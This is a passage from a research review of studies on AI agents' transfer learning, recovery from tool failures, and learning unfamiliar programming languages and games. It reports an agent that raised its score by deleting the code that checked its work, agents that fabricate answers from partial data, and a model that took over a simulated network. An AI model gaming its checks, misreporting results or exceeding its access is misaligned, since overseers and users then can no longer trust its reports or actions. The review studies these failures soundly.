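The training tasks mattered as well as the tools. When Cheng and colleagues trained the small model on software engineering tasks in the same kind of environment, its scores in physics, chemistry, biomedicine and long documents fell slightly. When they used the reading questions but put the texts in the prompt, the mathematics score was 37.7%, compared with 53.3% when the agent had to find the texts itself. In mathematics, practice at finding information seems to have helped more than the questions did, but in biomedicine, putting the texts in the prompt worked better.

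### From customer support to software

Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, has published two favourable studies with much larger models. In the first, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a simulated customer-support department at a fictional seller of computer parts. The simulation has 23 tools and more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records. A language model graded GLM 4.6's answers against criteria that specialists had written.

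After training, the agent's success rate on held-out tasks in the same department rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on a customer service benchmark set at a different retailer, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 applications, including marking coursework and managing servers. The trained agent was also more reliable on Toolathlon, solving 19 tasks in all three runs instead of 10. It took 33 turns per task instead of 28, which the researchers interpret as more thorough exploration.

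In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers, command lines and other office tools. None was a software engineering task, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Its success rate also rose by 2.8 points on difficult command-line tasks and by 9.6 points on Toolathlon.

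Across 731 pairs of attempts at the repair tasks, before and after training, the share of attempts in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although the reward did not specifically encourage testing. The share of retrieved information that the agent had already looked up fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and the average number of lines of code it added fell from 416 to 112. The agent also handled obstacles in office work better. In one task, the original model treated spreadsheet cells containing formulas as missing data, while the trained model reopened the file to read the calculated values.

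This is strong evidence that a troubleshooting habit can carry over from one kind of work to another. However, although the agent tested its repairs almost twice as often, it solved only about six more tasks in every hundred. Testing a repair helps only if the agent can find a better one when the test fails.

It is also unclear how much of the habit came from reinforcement learning. The model may have copied it earlier, when it was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. The researchers completed only one full training run, and their environment shares some tools with Toolathlon. In the Corecraft study, they credit the transfer to the realism and quality of Surge's environment, but they did not compare that environment with a cheaper or less realistic one.

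### An agent that could not move to the next pipeline

A shared set of tools does not guarantee transfer, even within one company. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) examines about 1,000 software failures at LinkedIn. In the company's full repair system, an agent fixes an error, rebuilds the software and continues if another error appears. This was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers built a simplified version in which each attempt starts from one predetermined error and allows fewer steps. Both versions give the agent the same ten tools.

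Qwen3-32B first learned to imitate successful repairs from the full system and was then trained in a simplified version of it. In the simplified version, its success rate rose from 17% to 24% on test problems and from 7% to 27% on a separate validation set. In the full system, the trained agent was only marginally better than the original model.

The training narrowed the agent's behaviour. The original model searched for files, read them, edited them, rebuilt the software and asked for help. After training, 71% of its tool calls were rebuilds and 14% were upgrades to dependencies, the outside packages a program needs. This was sensible for the training data, because 81% of the errors involved dependencies. The agent also learned to rerun builds that might have failed by chance. With longer training, success rose to 65%, but only because the agent started deleting the code that checked its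 work.

Upgrading a package and rebuilding is a guess that the most common fault is present, although it looks like generic troubleshooting. The guess was right under one set of conditions. An agent can learn such routines from thousands of varied repairs without learning how to diagnose an unusual fault.

### Whether a shared interface is enough

In many of the favourable results, the agent meets new problems through an interface it already knows, such as a command line or a search box. This would explain why training helped Cheng and colleagues' small model in so many subjects, and why search training helped with shopping.

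*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents in fictional worlds generated by rules. The agents had to search articles about invented people and facts to answer questions that required several linked facts. They then did better on searches about the real world, sometimes better than agents trained on real-world data. Because the training facts were invented, the agents could not have memorised useful ones, so they must have learned something about searching. The Qwen models also learned to search more when a question was harder. The number of linked facts per question contributed most to the transfer, which fits the Meta team's finding about environments that require longer plans.

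Other researchers keep the interface fixed. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to examine an agent's failures and identify abilities it lacks, such as finding the right customer record. It then generates practice environments for each ability, with the same tools and message formats as the target. Training in these environments raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate by about 15 points on a customer-service benchmark, to 48.2%, and by a similar amount in software repair. *AHD Agent* (Lv, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to design problem-solving rules for two kinds of optimisation problem. The model also did well on four held-out tasks that used the same process of generating, testing and revising rules.

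These gains are useful, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar obstacles than their size suggests. Kang and colleagues' system needs examples of the agent failing in the target environment before it can build the practice. And the LinkedIn agent, which kept its tools but faced a different sequence of events, hardly improved. A familiar interface saves the agent from having to learn new controls, but the procedure it learned may no longer be the right one.

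### Whether more environments help

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three things that people call scaling up environments: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. It argues that general agents need the third.

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The average gain in the three unseen environments was about 3.8 points, hardly more than the 3.4 points after training in one. The choice of environments and their order made a large difference. Training in the household and then on search produced an average gain of 15 points, while training in the household and then in the shop produced an average loss of about 5.

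The agents kept most of what they had practised. After training in the shop and then in TextCraft, the model scored 86.3 in the shop and 82.5 in TextCraft, about as well as models trained in only one of them. This looks more like labs adding skills one at a time, as Dwarkesh Patel describes, than general competence emerging from practice.

Larger collections of environments look more promising. *RLVE* (2025) trained each of four models on collections of different sizes, in which each environment generates reasoning problems of one kind. All four did better on 50 held-out environments as the training collection grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from variety and not simply from more practice. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a fixed amount of data. Qwen3-8B Base did better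 in mathematics after training on 20,000 programming problems of four kinds than after training on 20,000 of one kind. However, the tasks in both papers were reasoning problems, which don't involve the long sequences of actions that agents need.

For agents that use tools, *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters improved on an outside benchmark as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase helped less, which the researchers interpret as diminishing returns, but it also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that training on about 10,000 tasks in 1,000 artificial environments raised success by 7.8 points on one outside tool-use benchmark and 9.8 on another. All of these environments connected the model to its tools through the same standard, the Model Context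 Protocol, so the effect of variety is hard to separate from that of a familiar interface.

The kind of practice can matter as much as the number of environments. *State2State* (2026) explored a simulated laboratory at random, then trained an agent to reach the situations it had found. This transferred better to ALFWorld, a simulated household, than the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks written by people. Reaching many arbitrary situations may teach an agent how its actions change the world, while a fixed set of tasks rewards it for learning only what those tasks need. The two environments work in similar ways, though, so this is fairly near transfer.

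*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also suggests that some knowledge of how software responds is general. Researchers trained a model to predict what a command line would print after each command. Its predictions improved by 14 points for command lines, by about 12 for both software repair and web search, and by 5 for other tools. The gains outside the command line appeared within the first ten training steps, so training may have drawn out knowledge the model already had. Predicting an error is also easier than recovering from it, and the experiment did not measure whether the model became a better agent.

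### Model size and frontier-scale training

The available comparisons give only limited support to the idea that routines transfer better in larger models. The favourable Surge studies used far larger models than Xi and colleagues did, but Xi and colleagues' own 3B and 7B models gained almost exactly the same amount in held-out environments. LinkedIn's 32B model showed hardly any transfer, and Cheng and colleagues' training helped their 4B model more than their 30B one.

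Model size may matter more for longer tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models on workflows of up to 14 tool calls and tested them on longer ones that needed up to 28. As training progressed, the 4B and 8B models kept improving on the longer workflows, while the 1.7B model began to get worse. All three models improved on new combinations of familiar environments.

The small and large studies also differ less in transfer than in training gains. GLM 4.6 gained an average of about 5 points on the four outside benchmarks in the Corecraft study, compared with Xi and colleagues' 3 to 4 points in held-out environments. In the training environment, GLM 4.6 gained 11 points and Xi and colleagues' 7B model gained 41. These averages cover different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the small models transferred some of what they learned, although much of it was useful only in the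 training environment.

The closest thing to a frontier-scale experiment is in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. DeepSeek trained a version of the model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, using only artificial general-purpose tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget. It improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use. A related model, whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and programming, did not improve on them. This suggests that large size alone does not make practice at debugging code carry over to other tools. The result favours breadth of training, though DeepSeek tested only two mixtures of tasks and did not examine which habits had changed.

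DeepSeek published that experiment in December 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 have trained on a much wider range of work. To find out how well their routines transfer, a developer would have to withhold an entire kind of environment from training and then test the model there. Outside researchers cannot do this with a closed model. They can build a new environment and test the model in it, but if it succeeds, they usually cannot tell whether it transferred a general habit or had already practised in something very similar.

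## How agents recover when a tool fails, with and without an error message

Even if a troubleshooting routine works in a new environment, something has to prompt the agent to use it. The argument's third premise is that most obstacles produce a visible sign, have a documented solution, or can be overcome with a little trial and error. Researchers can test part of this by breaking a tool on purpose. In some runs the tool returns an error message (an explicit failure), and in others it returns a wrong result that looks normal (a silent failure). Agents often recover from explicit, temporary failures but rarely from silent ones, and the missing error message is only part of the reason.

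### Four ways to break a tool

To inject a fault, researchers place a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer passes most calls through, but at a chosen point it returns an error or a corrupted result. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, used this method to build ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that draw on 270 simulated tools for travel, shopping, finance and office work, among other things. An agent might have to look up a share price, convert it into euros and email the result. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four kinds of fault:

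| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The tool reports that the service is briefly unavailable, and the next call works | The tool reports that its owner has removed it, and it never works |
| Silent | One result is wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock | Every result from the tool is wrong |

An agent can recover from a temporary failure by retrying, but after a permanent one it has to switch to another tool, or stop if there is none. Every model gets the same false response on a given task. If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so no agent can avoid it by luck.

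Zhu and colleagues ran each model with ordinary instructions and again with a warning that tools might fail. The warning included instructions to consider whether results made sense, and to stop and report if nothing worked. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the nine models, without and with the warning.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
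|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 → 48.8 | 18.8 → 24.0 | 3.3 → 9.5 | 2.3 → 6.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 70.0% of tasks when there were no faults. Its average success rate across the four kinds of fault was 31.2% without the warning and 43.6% with it.

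A temporary failure has the same remedy whether or not the tool reports it. Yet without the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 59.8% of tasks when the failure was explicit and 6.8% when it was silent. Most of that gap must come from the model failing to notice that anything was wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents took a valid recovery step after a fault, regardless of what happened later in the task. With the warning, the nine models took one in 81% of cases after explicit temporary failures and 38% after explicit permanent ones. After silent failures, the rates were about 28% for temporary failures and 18% for permanent ones. An error message therefore helps a lot when the agent only needs to try again, but much less when it has to find another route or decide to give up. Agents did best on tasks where one tool could directly replace another, and worse where they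 had to replace a whole chain of tools.

### When failures are frequent

ToolMaze usually breaks one tool per task. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon (2026) made failures much more common. Each call had a 40% chance of failing, with or without an error message, up to five failures per task. They tested seven open models on ten sets of customer service and function-calling tasks. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. The one improvement was on a set of just 50 tasks, so it may be due to chance. Qwen3-4B had the largest drop, falling 46.7 points to 25.2% on one set of retail tasks, while the much larger Qwen3-235B lost 14 points on the same set.

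The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on tasks with injected failures. In some tasks a retry would work, in others the agent had to switch tools, and in the rest nothing would work. Training raised the model's success rate on 402 held-out retail tasks with failures from 20.1% to 26.4%. The untrained model succeeded on 64.3% of the same tasks when the tools worked, so training recovered about a seventh of the drop caused by the failures.

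Written notes helped the untrained model more than training did. The notes listed which tools could replace which, rules for retrying and stopping, and the estimated chance of recovering from each kind of error. The notes alone raised the success rate to 36.9%, and notes and training together raised it to 40.8%. But Chen and colleagues updated the notes after every task using the benchmark's result, and an agent in real use would rarely get such prompt and reliable feedback.

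The trained habit carried over only weakly to other work. Without notes, it raised scores by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a function-calling benchmark. For this small model, knowledge about particular tools helped more than a general habit of recovery.

### How the error message reaches the model

A model normally receives an error message in the same place as a successful tool result. Woo and colleagues sorted tool errors into four kinds and tested whether it matters where the message appears, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

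When the researchers left the error in its usual place, five of the six models in their first experiment repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary failures, and one never did. When they received a separate note about the failure, the same five models almost always responded correctly, so they were evidently capable of the right response but usually did not give it without the note.

The arrangement of the conversation also mattered. When the researchers deleted the failed call and put the note next to the user's original request, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unrecoverable error in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% with the unaltered conversation. When they kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. Stronger wording did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which had the same problem. It kept calling tools in all 60 tests even when the note included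 an instruction not to call any again.

The researchers built this note into the software that runs the models and tested it on ToolMaze. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success after temporary failures rose from 3% to 43%. The software gave the right advice for only about 30% of explicit errors, because it had to infer the type of error from the text. A version that was given the type of every injected fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. These gains show that the models could follow good advice, which is easier than diagnosing the error themselves.

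The note made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a test from Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) that injects one fault into each of 24 multi-step tasks. One likely reason is that most of the explicit faults did little lasting damage. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, and runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, so the note had little room to improve the result. Woo and colleagues also point out that correcting a single step may not change the final state of a long task.

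### What agents do with a wrong result

Kraishan also measured how often agents notice faults. The six models were Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen3 model, each paired with a version that reasons at length before it acts. They reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. If they would have reported problems at that last rate regardless of the result, the wrong value itself alerted them in only about 44% of the trials in which they would otherwise have reported nothing.

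The reasoning versions noticed problems 9 points less often than the ordinary versions but changed their next action 10 points more often. Both recovered about equally often. More deliberation apparently made the agents more likely to try something else without making them better at noticing problems.

When an agent didn't notice a wrong value, the final state of the task was often still intact, because the agent had only read the value without acting on it. The agent might still pass the value on to the user, so *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined agents' final answers. Its 30 tasks used real files, databases and a local web server, with nine kinds of fault. The table shows the percentage of runs with faults that ended in each way.

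| Model | Fabricated answer | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |

An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added up the rows it received but mistook them for the whole table.

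Agents fabricated answers most often, in 38.3% of runs, when a tool returned incomplete but plausible results. When the system refused permission to read a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. The researchers confirmed that the content of the response made the difference by changing only what the tool returned at the same point in the task. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a plain refusal.

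Kaynar and colleagues found that agents given partial or garbled data mostly accepted it the first time they saw it and built their answers on it. In 91% of these runs, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. There was little sign of agents making things up after many failed attempts, when they were running out of steps.

When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, the overall fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan instead compared reasoning models, which deliberated at length, with ordinary models, which could still comment between calls, so the two results may not conflict, though they seem to. A short remark that a table looks incomplete may be useful even if a long deliberation adds nothing.

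### A missing signal or a missing habit

Agents may overlook silent failures because they get no signal or because they have no habit of checking. The ToolMaze warning is good evidence for a missing habit. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on silent temporary failures from 6.8% to 43.3%, although the tools returned the same wrong results as before, so the model could detect many of them when warned. The warning also allowed the agent to give up, but that cannot explain the gain, because giving up does not count as success after a temporary failure.

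Other instructions to be careful did not help with silent failures. Kraishan told Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected, but it noticed 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to invent data, which reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after truncated results.

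The kind of corruption may explain much of the difference. Many of ToolMaze's wrong results contradict themselves or break a law of physics, so an attentive reader can spot them. A truncated table can pass for a complete one, so an agent can find the missing rows only by comparing the table with something else, such as a row count or last month's total. To check a result this way, the agent needs some idea of what the right one looks like, which it may not have in an unfamiliar system.

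Even a stronger model supervising the agents had this problem. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ordinary code to monitor the agents and check their final answers. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With truncated results, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor stepped in only after an error had appeared, and checking a total against the half of a table it was calculated from does not reveal that the other half is missing.

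#### What the outcome monitors added

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, automatically supplied the missing expectations about tool results. Their program examines runs in which the tools worked and collects rules that always held, such as that a price is positive or that a result repeats the city the agent asked about. When a later result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and attaches a message that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent may ignore the message.

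The researchers tested this on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, using two DeepSeek V4 models and two Qwen 3.7 models. The success rate rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, MiniMax M3 improved similarly, from 5 to 20 successes out of 80 tasks. The advantage remained when the DeepSeek models had extra time to reason.

Further experiments on the two DeepSeek models suggest that the monitors helped by listing recovery tools, not by making silent failures visible. When the warning came without the list, the agents did no better than with no message. Restoring the list raised success by 11.4 points. Naming the broken rule made no detectable difference compared with a general caution, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

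These agents could already see the other tools in their instructions, so the list added no new information, but it reminded them of a next step when they needed one. A failure signal alone was not enough for them to recover. ToolMaze's agents also often failed after explicit permanent errors. The ToolMaze warning may have helped Gemini partly because it also included instructions for handling a bad result.

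The monitors are less useful for failures their rules don't cover. They detected about 46% of injected faults modelled on real incidents. They caught 83% of the faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers, but only 22% of those hidden in plausible text. The agents' success rate did not improve, partly because they already completed about two thirds of these tasks despite the faults.

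False alarms limit how readily an agent should question tool results. In one check, the program flagged about 80% of silent faults and 1.4% of correct results. If 10 of 1,000 results were wrong, the program would flag about 8 of them and about 14 correct results, so nearly two in three warnings would be false. In tests without faults, the messages turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures.

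### When trying again stops helping

The multi-step tests give only limited support for the common claim that agents get stuck repeating the same failed call. After a fault, the agents in Loud/Quiet called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12 to 22% of trials, but they usually changed something about the call, and they repeated exactly the same call three times in less than 2% of trials. Very small models are more prone to repeating failed calls. In an experiment by Gumaan that Woo and colleagues describe, models with up to 1.7 billion parameters repeated a failed call 6% of the time without a record of it and 54% of the time with one. A clear description of the failure removed about three quarters of that increase.

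Repeated retries were of little use when the fault was permanent. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, agents that retried the same visibly failing call three or more times answered correctly in only 10.9% of runs. They failed honestly in 82.2%, but this may be because the faults that lead to repeated retries, such as refused permissions, are hard to mistake for data.

#### Repairs that gain less each round

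An agent that fixes its own code can also gain less from each new attempt. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models short programming problems and up to five chances to repair a wrong solution. They described the decline with the formula

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

- E(t) is the share of the still unsolved problems that the model solves at attempt t.
- E₀ is the share it solves at the start.
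- λ is the speed of the decline, so the share halves every 0.69/λ attempts.

The share halved about every half attempt for GPT-3.5-turbo (λ = 1.33) and every one and a half attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46). Most models lost 60 to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025), an earlier paper, reports the same pattern for three models. A version of GPT-4 was gaining almost nothing by its third attempt, while a small Qwen model kept improving until its fifth.

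Part of this decline would occur even if the models stayed equally good at debugging. The models fix the easy bugs first, so each later round starts with a harder set. The same happens with repeated retries, where temporary faults clear early and the lasting ones remain.

However, Adnan and Kuhn found that starting over could help. When they deleted the history partway through and gave the model only the original problem, Llama-3.1-8B solved 82.3% of problems, up from 72.6% with the same total number of attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved from 84.1% to 92.1%. The models had probably become stuck on a bad approach, since the difficulty of the remaining bugs cannot explain these gains.

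Starting over is a good approach when a model is writing a program, because it may well write a different one the next time. It is a worse response to a failed tool call. In Gumaan's experiment, the small models repeated the failed call most often when they restarted with no memory of it.

These results come from an older generation of models. By 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was solving every problem in about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure. Harder problems might still cause a decline in current models, but these figures cannot show how fast it would be.

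#### Retries that do the job twice

A retry can also repeat an action that already went through, as with the money transfer that timed out. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this danger in 12 workflows where an action takes effect but its confirmation gets lost. One of them is a subscription renewal.

The researchers imposed a fixed policy of repeating any failed call up to three times. With two small Llama models, this policy led to an action being carried out twice in 53.3% of trials. The rate was 65.6% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.3% with the open model GLM-5.2. Because the models did not choose the policy, these figures measure the danger of a blind retry with each model, not how often the model would have chosen to retry.

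The two newer models could complete most of the workflows when nothing failed. On those workflows, blind retrying recovered 78% of the time if the fault came before the action took effect, but only 21% of the time if it came afterwards. The agent may see the same timeout in both cases.

On four workflows where the confirmation was lost, checking first whether the action had already happened raised the recovery rate from 43% to 75%. The service can also solve the problem by recognising a repeated request and ignoring it. When Sah and colleagues added this feature to every service, agents recovered in 97% of cases and did not duplicate any actions.

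Actions that stopped halfway were much harder to repair. On the same four workflows, blind retrying never led to recovery, and checking the system's state first did so in 26% of cases, all in one workflow. In another workflow, an interrupted operation left a lock file in a code repository, and checking did not help because the procedure had no step for removing the file.

### Whether stronger models do better

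Of these tests, only ToolMaze included several leading commercial models of mid-2026. Woo et al. and Chen et al. tested only open models, many of them small. The strongest American models in Loud/Quiet, the fabrication experiments and UndoBench belong to the smaller Haiku and Flash families. None of the tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

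Among the six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. This trend is weakly supported because it rests on six models from different companies, and size is only a rough guide to ability. The warning also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with silent failures far more than it helped MiniMax-M2.7 or Qwen3.5-397B. Stronger models may therefore have more unused ability to detect bad results, and developers could train them to use it habitually by injecting silent faults during training.

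More capable agents also gain more from a new remedy. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on a file they could not read. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4 had to recognise the cause and know the command that fixes it. Outside a test, it would also have to consider whether the file's owner had blocked access on purpose.

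## Learning an unfamiliar system with and without documentation

When a tool breaks, an agent usually knows how the rest of its environment works. In an unfamiliar system, it has to learn the rules before it can tell what has gone wrong. A manual makes this easier because someone else has already worked out the concepts. Without one, the agent has to discover the rules by acting. The strongest models of late 2026 can do this very well in small, tidy systems, but many smaller models still cannot.

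### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

Brainfuck is a programming language with eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. It has no variables, so even adding two numbers means moving along a row of memory cells and changing them one unit at a time. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used Brainfuck and four other deliberately awkward languages to test models on unfamiliar code. GitHub had about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like the script of a play.

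The models received a language's documentation and one of 80 ordinary problems, such as adding two integers. The best models solved all 80 in Python. With only the documentation, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the five languages. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 points.

Error messages helped a little more. GPT-5.4 could run its program, see the error or wrong output, and revise, for up to five rounds. Its success rate rose from 2.5% to 6.2% in Brainfuck and from 2.5% to 11.2% in Befunge-98, where the program is a two-dimensional grid. Every model stayed at zero in Whitespace, which consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.

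In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could save files, reuse earlier work and run code as often as they liked, but had three official submissions per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved. For comparison, it also shows each agent's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to ordinary Python projects.

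| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 76.8 |

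GPT-5.4 had failed almost everywhere in the first experiment, yet as an agent it solved 319 of 320 problems. This strongly supports the argument that tools and trial and error can make up for unfamiliarity. But Kimi K2.5 gained very little from the same tools, even though it was within three points of Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary repairs.

The best agents wrote Python programs that generated their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse a working routine for addition, instead of keeping track of everything itself. When the researchers prohibited generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from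 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

Writing a program that writes another program is a standard idea that the agents did not have to invent, but the weaker agents evidently needed more than the idea. With written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 8. When Sharma and colleagues also supplied working helper code, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the helper code, and it stayed near the bottom whether it could run its code three times per problem or without limit.

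These languages are rare but public. The researchers could not inspect the closed models' training data, which may well have included some Brainfuck.

### Practice in an invented language

An invented language removes that doubt. *Multi-Turn RL for Code Debugging* (March 2026) described training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to repair programs in a new language for querying tables. Each task gave the model a faulty program, its intended output, and eight turns to read the documentation, inspect tables, run code and submit a repair. The table shows the percentage of test bugs the model fixed.

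| Training | One simple error | Error earlier in the program than its symptom | Two or three errors that change what the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best prompt | 50.5 | 12.0 | 0.6 |
| Imitating GPT-5-mini | 56.3 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 54.0 | 14.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 86.1 | 70.5 | 28.2 |

Having the manual and the error messages was not enough for the untrained model. Both were available in every row, so the experiment does not show how much either contributed. After the model had practised on 6,420 bugs, the language was no longer unfamiliar to it, although the test databases were new.

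Reinforcement learning also made the model inspect data less often, because the reward depended only on the final repair and running another version of the program used up only a turn. In one task, the program matched two tables on the wrong column. The untrained model inspected all the data, decided that the problem was duplicate rows and tried an operation that does not exist. The trained model inspected no data and kept running altered versions of the program until an error showed that one table had no column called "asset_id". It then chose the right column. This trial and error suits a system with frequent, accurate error messages. Nobody has tested whether the habit transfers to another language.

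### Games with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* is a set of 135 small games with no manual or error messages. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones.

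In LS20, one of the public games, the player carries a symbol that must match a target before they reach the goal. Touching a certain marker rotates the symbol. Moving uses energy, and the refuelling stations in the second level work only once, so a player who goes back to a used one expecting more runs out. The third level adds a marker that changes the symbol's colour, and by the fifth, the rotation marker moves around and the player has to time the contact. A player who has learned only which keys to press to win the first level has learned nothing they can use on the next. Random play beats the first level once in 355 tries, far more often than the designers' limit of once in 10,000 for an ordinary level.

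The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level,

S = (h / a)²

- h is the number of actions that a typical successful person took.
- a is the number the AI took.
- S is the score for the level, which is zero if the AI never finishes it.

An AI that needs 20 actions to finish a level that takes a person 10 scores 25% on that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An AI can earn a small bonus for using fewer actions than a person, but not enough to make up for an unfinished level.

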